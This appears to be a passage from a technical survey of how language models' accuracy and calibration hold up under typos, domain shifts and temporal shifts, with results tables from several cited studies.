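The benchmark has 4,200 triplets, with 200 questions for each combination of task and kind of error. Each kind of error has its own questions, so the same question can be compared across levels but not across kinds of error. Yu and colleagues left out questions with too few editable words for two levels, which probably removed many short questions.

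They protected the parts of a question that most obviously determine its answer, such as numbers, formulas and the two words whose meanings a model has to compare. They also excluded edits that produce certain other words, such as "d'eux" ("of them") becoming "deux" ("two"). Some collisions remain, such as "d'une" ("of a") becoming "dune", the French word for a sand dune.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro, checked every triplet for edits that changed the task or made the original answer no longer fit. Three people with at least upper-intermediate French then reviewed 26 triplets that Gemini had failed or not properly assessed, and 210 others chosen at random. Yu and colleagues replaced four triplets, three of them because of the reviewers' verdicts. If all three came from the random sample, about 1.4% of the triplets that no person saw would have similar faults. That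 is large enough to matter, since the models lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points of accuracy at the high level. The reviewers did not do the tasks themselves, so there is no human accuracy for comparison.

### Accuracy and probabilities in six models

The six open models come from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and have 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt ends with the French for "The correct option is (", and the model's probabilities for the option letters serve as its confidence. The models do not reason before answering, so the results may not carry over to models that do. Since nothing is sampled, the same question should always get the same probabilities, and the experiment needs no repeated trials.

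The table shows the results on 3,360 test triplets. Each cell gives the values for the original, low and high versions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | NLL | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96 / 73.18 / 72.17 | 0.370 / 0.379 / 0.388 | 0.654 / 0.668 / 0.681 | 4.67 / 4.88 / 5.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39 / 78.01 / 77.08 | 0.314 / 0.318 / 0.323 | 0.571 / 0.579 / 0.589 | 6.49 / 5.82 / 6.02 |
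| Qwen3-32B | 80.65 / 80.48 / 79.97 | 0.276 / 0.283 / 0.289 | 0.506 / 0.520 / 0.529 | 3.77 / 4.20 / 4.57 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41 / 61.67 / 61.07 | 0.597 / 0.603 / 0.608 | 1.123 / 1.127 / 1.130 | 23.95 / 24.09 / 24.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86 / 75.68 / 74.70 | 0.394 / 0.399 / 0.407 | 0.789 / 0.796 / 0.806 | 16.41 / 16.17 / 16.76 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66 / 78.07 / 78.04 | 0.368 / 0.377 / 0.379 | 0.873 / 0.891 / 0.897 | 16.44 / 16.69 / 16.63 |

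Accuracy falls and the Brier score and NLL rise at both steps in every model, but the changes are small. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only accuracy losses that remain statistically significant are those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at the high level. Qwen3-32B still shows significant increases in Brier score and NLL at both levels, so these metrics can detect damage too slight to show up reliably in accuracy. None of the changes in the Gemma models is significant on its own.

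Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy, but that their probabilities don't consistently worsen less. At the high level, accuracy losses shrink with size in both families, from 1.79 to 0.68 points in Qwen and from 1.34 to 0.63 in Gemma. At the low level, however, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model loses more than the 12-billion one, 0.60 points compared with 0.18. The results for probabilities are also mixed. Qwen3-32B loses about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B at the high level, but its NLL rises by 0.024, compared with 0.018 for the smaller model, and its Brier score also rises more. In Gemma, the largest model has the largest rise in NLL but the smallest in Brier score.

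Typos lowered accuracy the most. Averaged over the six models, the loss at the high level was 2.4 points for typos, 0.6 for missing accents and 0.5 for missing apostrophes. Accents and typos affect the same share of words, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Missing apostrophes alter about 5% of the words, so they are better compared with the low level of typos, which alters a similar share and lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on average. A plausible reason is that French speakers often omit accents and apostrophes online, so the models have probably seen many words written this way, whereas any particular typo is rare.

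Gemma-3-27B loses 1.6 points of accuracy from typos at the low level and 1.1 at the high level. The difference is only six of 1,120 questions, so it isn't evidence that more typos help. But it shows that accuracy doesn't have to fall at every step when edits are nested, because an additional typo can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The model's NLL still rose between the two levels.

### Why calibration error doesn't follow the other scores

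The Brier score and NLL can get worse even if a model's answer stays the same. If typos lower the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 80% on a question with two options, the Brier score rises from 0.02 to 0.08 and the NLL from 0.11 to 0.22. In all six French models, the average probability of the correct answer fell at both error levels, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points at the high level.

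ECE stays the same if confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount. If one falls more than the other, the effect depends on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident to begin with. The next table shows the changes from the original to the high version, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.79 | −1.03 | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.31 | −1.46 | −0.46 |
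| Qwen3-32B | −0.68 | −1.41 | +0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −1.34 | −1.10 | +0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.16 | −0.81 | +0.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.63 | −0.49 | +0.19 |

Qwen3-8B was already overconfident, and its accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so its ECE rose. Qwen3-14B was also overconfident, but its confidence fell slightly faster than its accuracy, so its ECE fell. Qwen3-32B was underconfident on clean text, and its confidence fell twice as fast as its accuracy, so it became more underconfident and its ECE rose.

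ECE can also stay stable while accuracy changes at particular confidence levels. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 40% and 50%, it answered 50.9% of the original questions correctly but only 33.6% of the high versions, although its average confidence was about 46% in both cases. Yu and colleagues chose this example from 60 groups, ten confidence ranges for each of six models, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

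### Which answers change

One mathematics question asks for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer, 300, in the low-error version, which is missing some accents. Removing one more accent made it choose a different option, although the numbers and the options had not changed.

Such flips were more common than the accuracy losses suggest. At the high level, Gemma-3-4B went from right to wrong on 5.3% of the questions and from wrong to right on 4.0%, for a net loss of 1.3 points. It also switched from one wrong answer to another on 2.3%. Gemma-3-27B was almost equally accurate at the low and high levels, but the share of its answers that differed from those on clean text rose from 3.8% to 5.4%.

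Yu and colleagues then measured how close each original decision had been by its *margin*, the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options. For each model, they sorted the questions it had answered correctly into four equal groups by margin. In five of the six models, 83% to 94% of the right-to-wrong flips at the high level came from the group with the smallest margins, compared with 63% in Gemma-3-4B. For Qwen3-8B, this means that about 16% of the closest decisions became wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

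Some of this concentration is unavoidable, since a small change in probability can only reverse a close decision. The result is still useful because one can compute the margin before any errors occur and have a person check the close decisions. Other kinds of shift may be less predictable. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found only a modest correlation between a model's uncertainty and how much irrelevant text changed its answers.

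As a control, Yu and colleagues deleted the altered words instead of misspelling them. They measured the gap between the scores of the correct option and the highest-scoring wrong option. Misspelling the words reduced this gap only 20% to 32% as much as deleting them, so the models evidently recovered most of the information in the misspelt words. On questions that the two smaller Gemma models got wrong only after the words were misspelt, they did better with those words deleted, which suggests that the misspellings had misled them. This evidence is weaker because choosing questions on which the misspelt version failed favours the deleted version.

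### Reusing a temperature and correcting the spelling

Yu and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted on clean text still works when people's messages contain a few errors. They fitted one for each model on the original versions of 840 separate triplets. These temperatures improved ECE, Brier score and NLL in all six models at both levels of error. Temperatures fitted on the misspelt versions were almost the same as those fitted on clean text, for example 1.17 and 1.15 for Qwen3-8B.

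They also tried correcting the text before the model reads it. The spelling checker LanguageTool suggested corrections, and a program accepted the first suggestion if it restored an apostrophe or an accent or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table shows both methods at the high error level for two of the models.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Brier score | NLL |
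|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no correction | 72.17 | 5.61 | 0.388 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-8B, temperature | 72.17 | 2.43 | 0.384 | 0.675 |
| Qwen3-8B, spelling | 73.10 | 5.02 | 0.378 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-8B, both | 73.10 | 1.85 | 0.374 | 0.660 |
| Gemma-3-27B, no correction | 78.04 | 16.63 | 0.379 | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-27B, temperature | 78.04 | 3.10 | 0.323 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-3-27B, spelling | 78.27 | 16.41 | 0.371 | 0.879 |
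| Gemma-3-27B, both | 78.27 | 3.41 | 0.316 | 0.592 |

The temperature mostly removes overconfidence that the model already had on clean text, which is why it helps Gemma so much. Spelling correction undoes part of the damage from the errors. Using both gave the lowest Brier score and NLL for every model at both levels, though not always the lowest ECE.

The shared temperature raised NLL on some of the seven datasets. Yu and colleagues removed most of these increases by fitting a separate temperature on each dataset's clean questions. For these mild errors, the best temperature therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the spelling.

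Spelling correction recovered between 18% and 59% of the accuracy lost at the high level, but it also caused new mistakes. For Qwen3-8B, it fixed 83 wrong answers but made 52 correct ones wrong. The gains for Qwen3-32B and the two smaller Gemma models are too small to rule out chance. On clean text, the correction changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The test favours the method, though, because the program accepts exactly the three kinds of correction that undo the benchmark's own errors. It would not correct a missing letter or two swapped letters.

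### Heavier noise in earlier models

Earlier work on smaller models was less encouraging about reusing a temperature. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that temperature scaling further reduced the calibration error of BERT and the similar RoBERTa on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar data, training the models to be less certain helped. In *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested temperatures on text with four kinds of noise, each at five levels. In one series, they added more and more character errors to Twitter messages that BERT sorted into six emotions.

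| Noise | Accuracy (%) | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature from clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.13 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 83.53 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| 20% | 67.78 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| 30% | 51.60 | 0.291 | 0.284 |
| 40% | 37.25 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 31.15 | 0.301 | 0.292 |

Temperature scaling hardly helps on this task at any degree of noise. BERT was so well calibrated on clean messages that the fitted temperature was only 1.03, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Zhang, Yao and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling performs poorly even under slight noise, but on their other two tasks, the fitted temperatures were between 1.46 and 1.71 and reduced the average ECE on noisy text by 34% to 41%.

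This also explains most of the contrast with the French results. A temperature fitted on clean text can correct the overconfidence already present on that text, but not what the noise adds. The French errors added less than one point to any model's ECE, while 10% noise added eight points to BERT's. At the highest degrees of Lee and colleagues' synonym series, a clean-text temperature likewise reduced the calibration error but left much of it.

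Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore raise the temperature as the text moves away from the clean data:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1 + d)\,T_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $d$ is a measure of the shift. The better of the two measures is the relative increase in the entropy of the model's probabilities on noisy text. Using it in the emotion task reduced BERT's ECE, averaged over all kinds and degrees of noise, from 0.212 with the clean-text temperature to 0.076. It did about as well as an existing refinement of temperature scaling at the mildest degree of noise, and better at higher degrees.

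The method needs no correct answers for the noisy text. However, $d$ as defined compares each noisy message with its clean version, and real messages don't come with one. A user would have to compare a batch of new messages with a different batch of clean ones, and the entropy could then also rise because the new messages are about harder topics.

### Confidence thresholds that miss their target

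Many applications accept a model's answers when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested whether a threshold chosen on clean text still gives the expected accuracy on text with errors.

The models in the test receive a message and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe, and Laya is an open model with about 322 million parameters in the version tested. They had to recognise what people wanted from short commands in Portuguese and English, with five options per command. The threshold for accepting answers is the lowest at which the clean calibration data give 95% credibility that accuracy among accepted answers exceeds the 95% target.

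Anyone who sets such a threshold has to know what the model's "confidence" measures. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found that several models of this type compute their reported confidence from the entropy of all the probabilities. In one example, the chosen option has a probability of 0.896 but a reported confidence of 0.632. Brom avoids this problem by using the highest probability.

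Brom added typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the words. A mixed condition also swapped neighbouring words and removed capitals, punctuation and accents. Brom then chose a threshold on each of 1,000 samples of clean text and counted how often the result missed the target. The table shows the mixed condition with typos in 10% of the words.

| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, mixed errors (%) | Target missed, clean | Target missed, mixed errors |
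|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0 | 93.9 | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1 | 94.8 | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2 | 64.6 | 18% | 98% |
| Laya, as released | English | 81.6 | 74.4 | 1% | 18% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3 | 93.9 | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3 | 93.9 | 0% | 97% |

Brom states that the thresholds met their target on clean text for every system, but the released Laya model missed it in 18% of the Portuguese samples. Errors in the text made failures much more common in every row. Learn then Test, a statistical method with a formal guarantee, failed in the same way because its guarantee assumes that the new text resembles the calibration text.

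The percentages show how often a threshold missed the target, but not by how much. On clean text, the fine-tuned Laya model was accurate enough to accept nearly every command and still meet the target. On text with errors, its accuracy over all commands was 93.9%, so a failure rate of 100% probably means it missed the target by about one point. Jev probably missed by even less in English.

How often Jev misses the target depends on how far above it the accepted answers were to begin with. Jev is less accurate in Portuguese than in English, but it misses the target less often in Portuguese. In a separate analysis, its thresholds accepted 975 of 1,000 commands in Portuguese and 994 in English. The stricter Portuguese threshold plausibly excluded many of the doubtful commands before any errors appeared.

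A good temperature doesn't solve this problem. It changes the confidence values but hardly changes the ranking of the answers, and the threshold moves with the values. When Brom chose thresholds for the fine-tuned Laya model on clean text with a target of 99%, the thresholds accepted an average of 883 of 1,000 commands with temperature scaling and 882 without. So ECE can stay low under mild errors, as in the French benchmark, while a threshold with little margin misses its target.

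High confidence also gives little protection against a harmful typo. Brom searched for the single typo that most lowered the probability of the fine-tuned Laya model's answer, and these typos changed the answers to 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands. In English, "open temprature" made the model choose to play music instead of checking the weather. Half of the answers that changed in these attacks had a probability of at least 0.9999 before the errors. In the French result, mostly close decisions changed, but that result covers random errors in other models, and a search for the most harmful typo is a much harder test.

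Brom recommends choosing thresholds on text that contains the same errors as the messages people will send. Training on errors also helps. When half of Laya's fine-tuning examples contained random errors, its accuracy in the mixed condition rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, with no loss on clean text. In Portuguese, this recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the errors.

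## Shifts between real text sources and over time

The main objection to series of artificially altered text is that real texts differ in topic, style and purpose all at once, so results on altered text may not carry over to real text.

The best evidence for this objection comes from images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested many trained networks on both artificially altered photographs and photographs that differed naturally from the training data. Robustness to the artificial changes predicted robustness to the natural ones weakly at best. Methods meant to make networks more robust often did not improve robustness to natural shifts, and training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several of them. The paper also argues that such comparisons must control for accuracy on unshifted photographs,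 because a network that does well on shifted ones may just be better at recognising pictures in general.

For text, researchers have mostly studied natural shifts directly, by mixing two sources, comparing many pairs of sources, or testing on texts of different ages.

### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT to answer questions from SQuAD, the collection of passages and questions that van Buuren later shortened in steps. They then drew test questions from a mixture of two sources:

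$$p_{\text{test}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{source}} + (1 - \alpha)\, q_{\text{unk}}$$

Here $p_{\text{source}}$ is the distribution of SQuAD questions, $q_{\text{unk}}$ is the distribution of questions from another collection that the developers have not seen, and $\alpha$ is the share of SQuAD questions in the mixture. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from five other collections. As $\alpha$ changes, BERT's plain accuracy on the mixture only moves linearly between its score on SQuAD and its score on the other collection.

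Kamath and colleagues let their system decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold. They measured the highest *coverage* (the share of questions answered) it could reach while at least 80% of its answers were right.

The simplest measure of confidence is the model's own probability for its answer, but it is misleading when SQuAD questions are mixed with unfamiliar ones. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. If equal numbers of both get that probability, BERT answers about 62% of them correctly, and no threshold on the probability can separate the SQuAD questions from the unfamiliar ones.

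Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a *calibrator*, a small second model that predicts whether an answer is right. It uses the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data included questions from a third collection that was not used in the test. The table shows average coverage on even mixtures.

| Source of the confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
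|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's probability, with the third collection added to BERT's training data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Averaging 30 runs with test-time dropout did about as well as the best calibrator in the table, with 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, but took 30 times as much computation.

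Kamath and colleagues then varied $\alpha$ from all unfamiliar to all familiar questions, in both the test data and the calibrator's training data. The calibrator was clearly better than BERT's own probability on mixtures, but hardly better at either end. This is because a threshold depends only on the order of the confidences. If every question is unfamiliar, BERT is overconfident about all of them, but their order can still be good. On a mixture, this overconfidence ranks unfamiliar questions too high among the familiar ones. Testing only at the two ends would not have shown this difference between the methods.

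The calibrator may work partly by identifying which collection a question comes from. Passages differ greatly in length between collections, and coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without passage length as an input to the calibrator. The calibrator might therefore help less when unfamiliar questions come with passages of the usual length.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to models that choose among fixed options, like those in Brom's test. They combine several signs of uncertainty into one learned score and use Learn then Test to set the threshold for answering, aiming for at most 10% errors among the answers given. The error rate exceeded this target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 when they used the highest probability as the score.

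### Telling a harder source from an unfamiliar one

When a model does worse on a new source, the new text may be unfamiliar, or it may just be harder. To tell which, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, also train a model on the new source. Let $SS$ be the score of a model trained and tested on the old source, $ST$ its score on the new one, and $TT$ the score of a model trained and tested on the new one. They define two drops:

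$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

The source drop equals the target drop plus $SS - TT$, which expresses how much harder the new source is. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three invented domains:

| Trained on | Tested on | $SS$ | $ST$ | $TT$ | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
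| C | A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |

The source drop is 15 points for both B and C. But the model trained on A does better on C than a model trained on C, which scores only 70. The drop on C occurs because C is 20 points harder than A. In the opposite direction, from C to A, the score rises by 15 points, even though the model trained on C does 5 points worse on A than a model trained on A.

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models. Each of their seven tasks has five or six domains, such as reviews of books, beauty products and airlines. The table shows results for some of the larger fine-tuned models. Scores run from 0 to 100, but scores for some tasks are not comparable with those for others.

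| Task | Average, same domain | Average, other domain | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 96.2 | 94.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.4 | 88.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Sentiment about particular aspects of a product or service | 72.0 | 50.2 | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| Questions about a passage | 74.5 | 74.1 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Summaries | 62.4 | 61.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

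Average drops are small except in aspect-based sentiment, where models lose more than 20 points. Large chat models were not fine-tuned for this experiment, so their source domain is the domain of the worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4's largest source drop on review sentiment was 11 points, but its largest target drop was 2, so at least 9 of those 11 points must come from the target domain being harder.

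Calderon and colleagues conclude from such results that *challenge sets*, collections of artificial or deliberately difficult items, make the problem look worse than it usually is under natural shifts. This is plausible, but their benchmark contains no challenge sets, so they infer it indirectly from natural shifts to harder domains, where the source drop is large even if the target drop is not.

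Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models and tested them on both natural shifts and artificial challenge sets, using 101 pairs of training and test sets from published research. All the test sets with accuracy below 44% were challenge sets, but challenge sets varied widely in difficulty. When models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the best score was 42.5 points below the in-domain score on one challenge set and 6.7 points above it on another. Natural shifts could also be severe, with a loss of 24.9 points on questions about news articles. One therefore can't infer the severity of a shift from whether it is natural or artificial.

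In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the opposite complaint, that earlier out-of-domain tests were too mild. For instance, a model trained on Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on such reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews. Gupta and colleagues' results support the complaint, since for 14 of their pairs, at least one model with an in-domain accuracy above 90% lost at most 3 points out of domain.

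Yuan and colleagues responded with BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets in five tasks. They favoured test sets that differed from the training data and caused the largest drops in performance. This makes the benchmark hard, but it also means that BOSS can't show how severe natural shifts usually are. One of the test sets, DynaSent, includes sentences that people wrote to mislead models. The Amazon model scores only 47.4% on it, a source drop of 43.5 points. Some of that drop may come from DynaSent being harder, and one could measure how much by training a model on its more than 93,000 training examples.

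### Testing on older and newer text

Many texts are dated, so researchers can order them by time and know how far apart they are. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues argued that researchers should test language models on text from after the training period, since people will use them on such text. They found that performance got worse the later the test text was. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that, on news summarisation data, a model trained once, in January 2012, had a 30% higher perplexity on later months than a model updated with more recent data.

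Later text may also just be harder to predict. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, control for this. For each of three collections of web text starting in 2013, they trained a separate small model on each year and tested it on all the years. With $L(s,t)$ for the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$, they report the excess loss:

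$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Excess loss, which uses the same comparison as the target drop, grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test text, and it was greater when the test text was newer. But web collections from different years also differ for reasons other than time. In 2017, the organisation that collects the web pages widened its coverage, and the number of different websites in the data doubled or tripled.

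Large models trained on many years of text do not always do worse on newer items. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The models' accuracy fell with the year of publication when they predicted citations in scientific papers, but rose when they answered questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. Those news articles all appeared years before the models did, so their dates probably don't measure distance from the training period.

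In both tasks, though, recent scores best predicted the next year's score. The same held for 19 open models on 12 datasets. Predictions got gradually worse as the age of the score increased from 1 to 48 months. Using only the latest score instead of the average of all earlier ones reduced the mean prediction error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. A benchmark score that pools many years can therefore be a poor estimate of how a model will do next.

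*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tracked accuracy month by month before and after each model's training data ended. Language models generated 31,510 questions from news published between 2020 and 2024, each about an outcome that nobody could have known before the article appeared. The table shows percentage accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Training data end | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
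|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

Average accuracy across eight models fell from 58.3% at the start of the period to 51.7% at the end. On true-or-false questions it fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, but two of the models increasingly refused to answer, and Dai and colleagues counted refusals as errors. Without those two models, the yearly average still fell, from 66.7% in 2020 to 57.2% in 2024.

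Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to outdated training data. Some of it surely has this cause, because a model has to forecast the answer to a question about an event after its training cutoff rather than recall it. However, accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all models, although their training data end at different times. Dai and colleagues suspect that training collections contain less text from after that date, but harder questions would produce the same pattern. Most models' accuracy declined even when they could read the article that contained the answer, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that the models are not up to date with current language. Training a model on newer text and testing it on questions from all five years would help to separate the effect of outdated training data from that of harder questions.

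How researchers write the questions also affects whether performance declines after the cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline in eight leading models over 26 months, using questions that a language model had generated from research papers. Other researchers had reported a decline on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, but it disappeared when a language model rephrased the problems. Perhaps the original wording helped mainly with old problems that the models had already seen in training.

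The correct answer to a question can also change over time, which is a concept shift. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers have changed with new evidence. The models' performance fell sharply when a question required the current answer, and they often gave the outdated one.

### Estimating the distance between text sources

Researchers can use months to order texts within one series, but not to tell whether film reviews or tweets are further from product reviews. To order different sources, they estimate a distance from the texts themselves.

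Calderon and colleagues use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares how often each word occurs. With $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ for the frequencies of word $w$ in the two sources and $M$ for their average,

$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if each word is equally frequent in both sources and 1 if the sources share no words. In fine-tuned models, its rank correlation with the target drop was 0.73 for review sentiment but only 0.02 for questions about a passage. The average divergence was similar for aspect-based sentiment (0.27) and questions about a passage (0.30), yet models lost an average of 23 points in the first task and 0.6 in the second.

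Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, compared four measures and found that the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement that turns one set of points into another, predicted performance best. A Jensen–Shannon measure predicted it worst. Their evidence is weak because they estimated each distance from 20 texts per source and each correlation from only three test sets. A model trained on IMDb also scored 17% on another set of film reviews, where guessing between positive and negative gives 50%. A score so far below chance suggests that the labels are numbered in opposite ways in the two datasets, in which case the apparent drop would not show how distance affects performance.

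In a third method, Yuan and colleagues turn every text into an embedding, average the embeddings of each dataset, and compute the cosine similarity of the averages. The table shows the similarity they computed between each dataset and the Amazon training data, here multiplied by 100, next to the accuracy of the Amazon model.

| Test set | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
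| DSC (products) | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent (misleading sentences) | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb (films) | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST (films) | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9 |

If this order were treated as a graded shift, accuracy would collapse at the second step and then recover. The comparison is not quite fair because DSC and IMDb have no neutral texts, but Yelp has them, and accuracy on it also recovers after DynaSent.

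Any such measure detects some kinds of change and misses others. Shuffling the words in every sentence doesn't affect word counts, but each new misspelling is counted as a new word. Calderon and colleagues also leave out very common words, which usually include "not", so deleting "not" from every review might not change the distance, although it would reverse many of the correct answers. Embeddings miss other changes, depending on how their model was trained. How much a shift lowers accuracy also depends on what the task requires. For these reasons, no measure puts typos, missing context, new topics and the passage of time on one scale, and a distance of 0.3 doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in accuracy.

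Saeed and colleagues score how likely an answer is to be wrong, and they deliberately leave distance from the reference data out of that score. In their tests, some questions far from the reference data were easy, while some that resembled it received confident wrong answers. They use distance only to choose which threshold to apply.

### Variables missing from the text

Even a perfect comparison of two sets of texts can miss variables that affect a model's performance. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two kinds. Some are external to the text, such as who wrote or judged it, and others are in the text, but the model loses them when it turns the text into numbers.

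In one example, readers rated sentences from two sources on a scale from negative to positive. The sources differ in how positive the writers meant their sentences to be. Readers' ratings are related to that intention, but no one can determine it with certainty from the text.

Such variables cause trouble when a tester has no correct answers for the new source. A common solution is to take familiar texts with known answers and give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. This works only if a model does equally well on similar texts from both sources. Lin and colleagues give a limit on the error in the estimated loss when it does not:

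$$|\text{error}| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $C_Y$ measures how much the missing variables would improve predictions of the model's loss;
- $C_D$ measures how much they would add to the known differences between the sources;
- $\rho$ measures how closely those two contributions are related;
- $\sigma$ and $\nu$ can be computed from the available data.

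A missing variable therefore does no harm if it has no effect on the loss or is equally distributed in both sources.

To test this, Lin and colleagues compared competition mathematics problems with two altered versions, one that changes only surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the logic. For GPT-4.1, the weighted estimate was too optimistic on both versions, and more so when the logic had changed. A more pessimistic estimate that allows for missing variables reached the true performance. But this alone is weak support, because any such estimate will reach it if one assumes the missing variables matter enough. A tester who doesn't have the correct answers has to choose how much to assume they matter, for instance by hiding some known features and measuring the effect.

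Two real text sources may differ in who wrote the texts and who judged them, and either difference could explain a drop in performance. Neither can explain a drop in an artificial series, such as one made by a program that adds typos to reviews, because the writers and judges stay the same.
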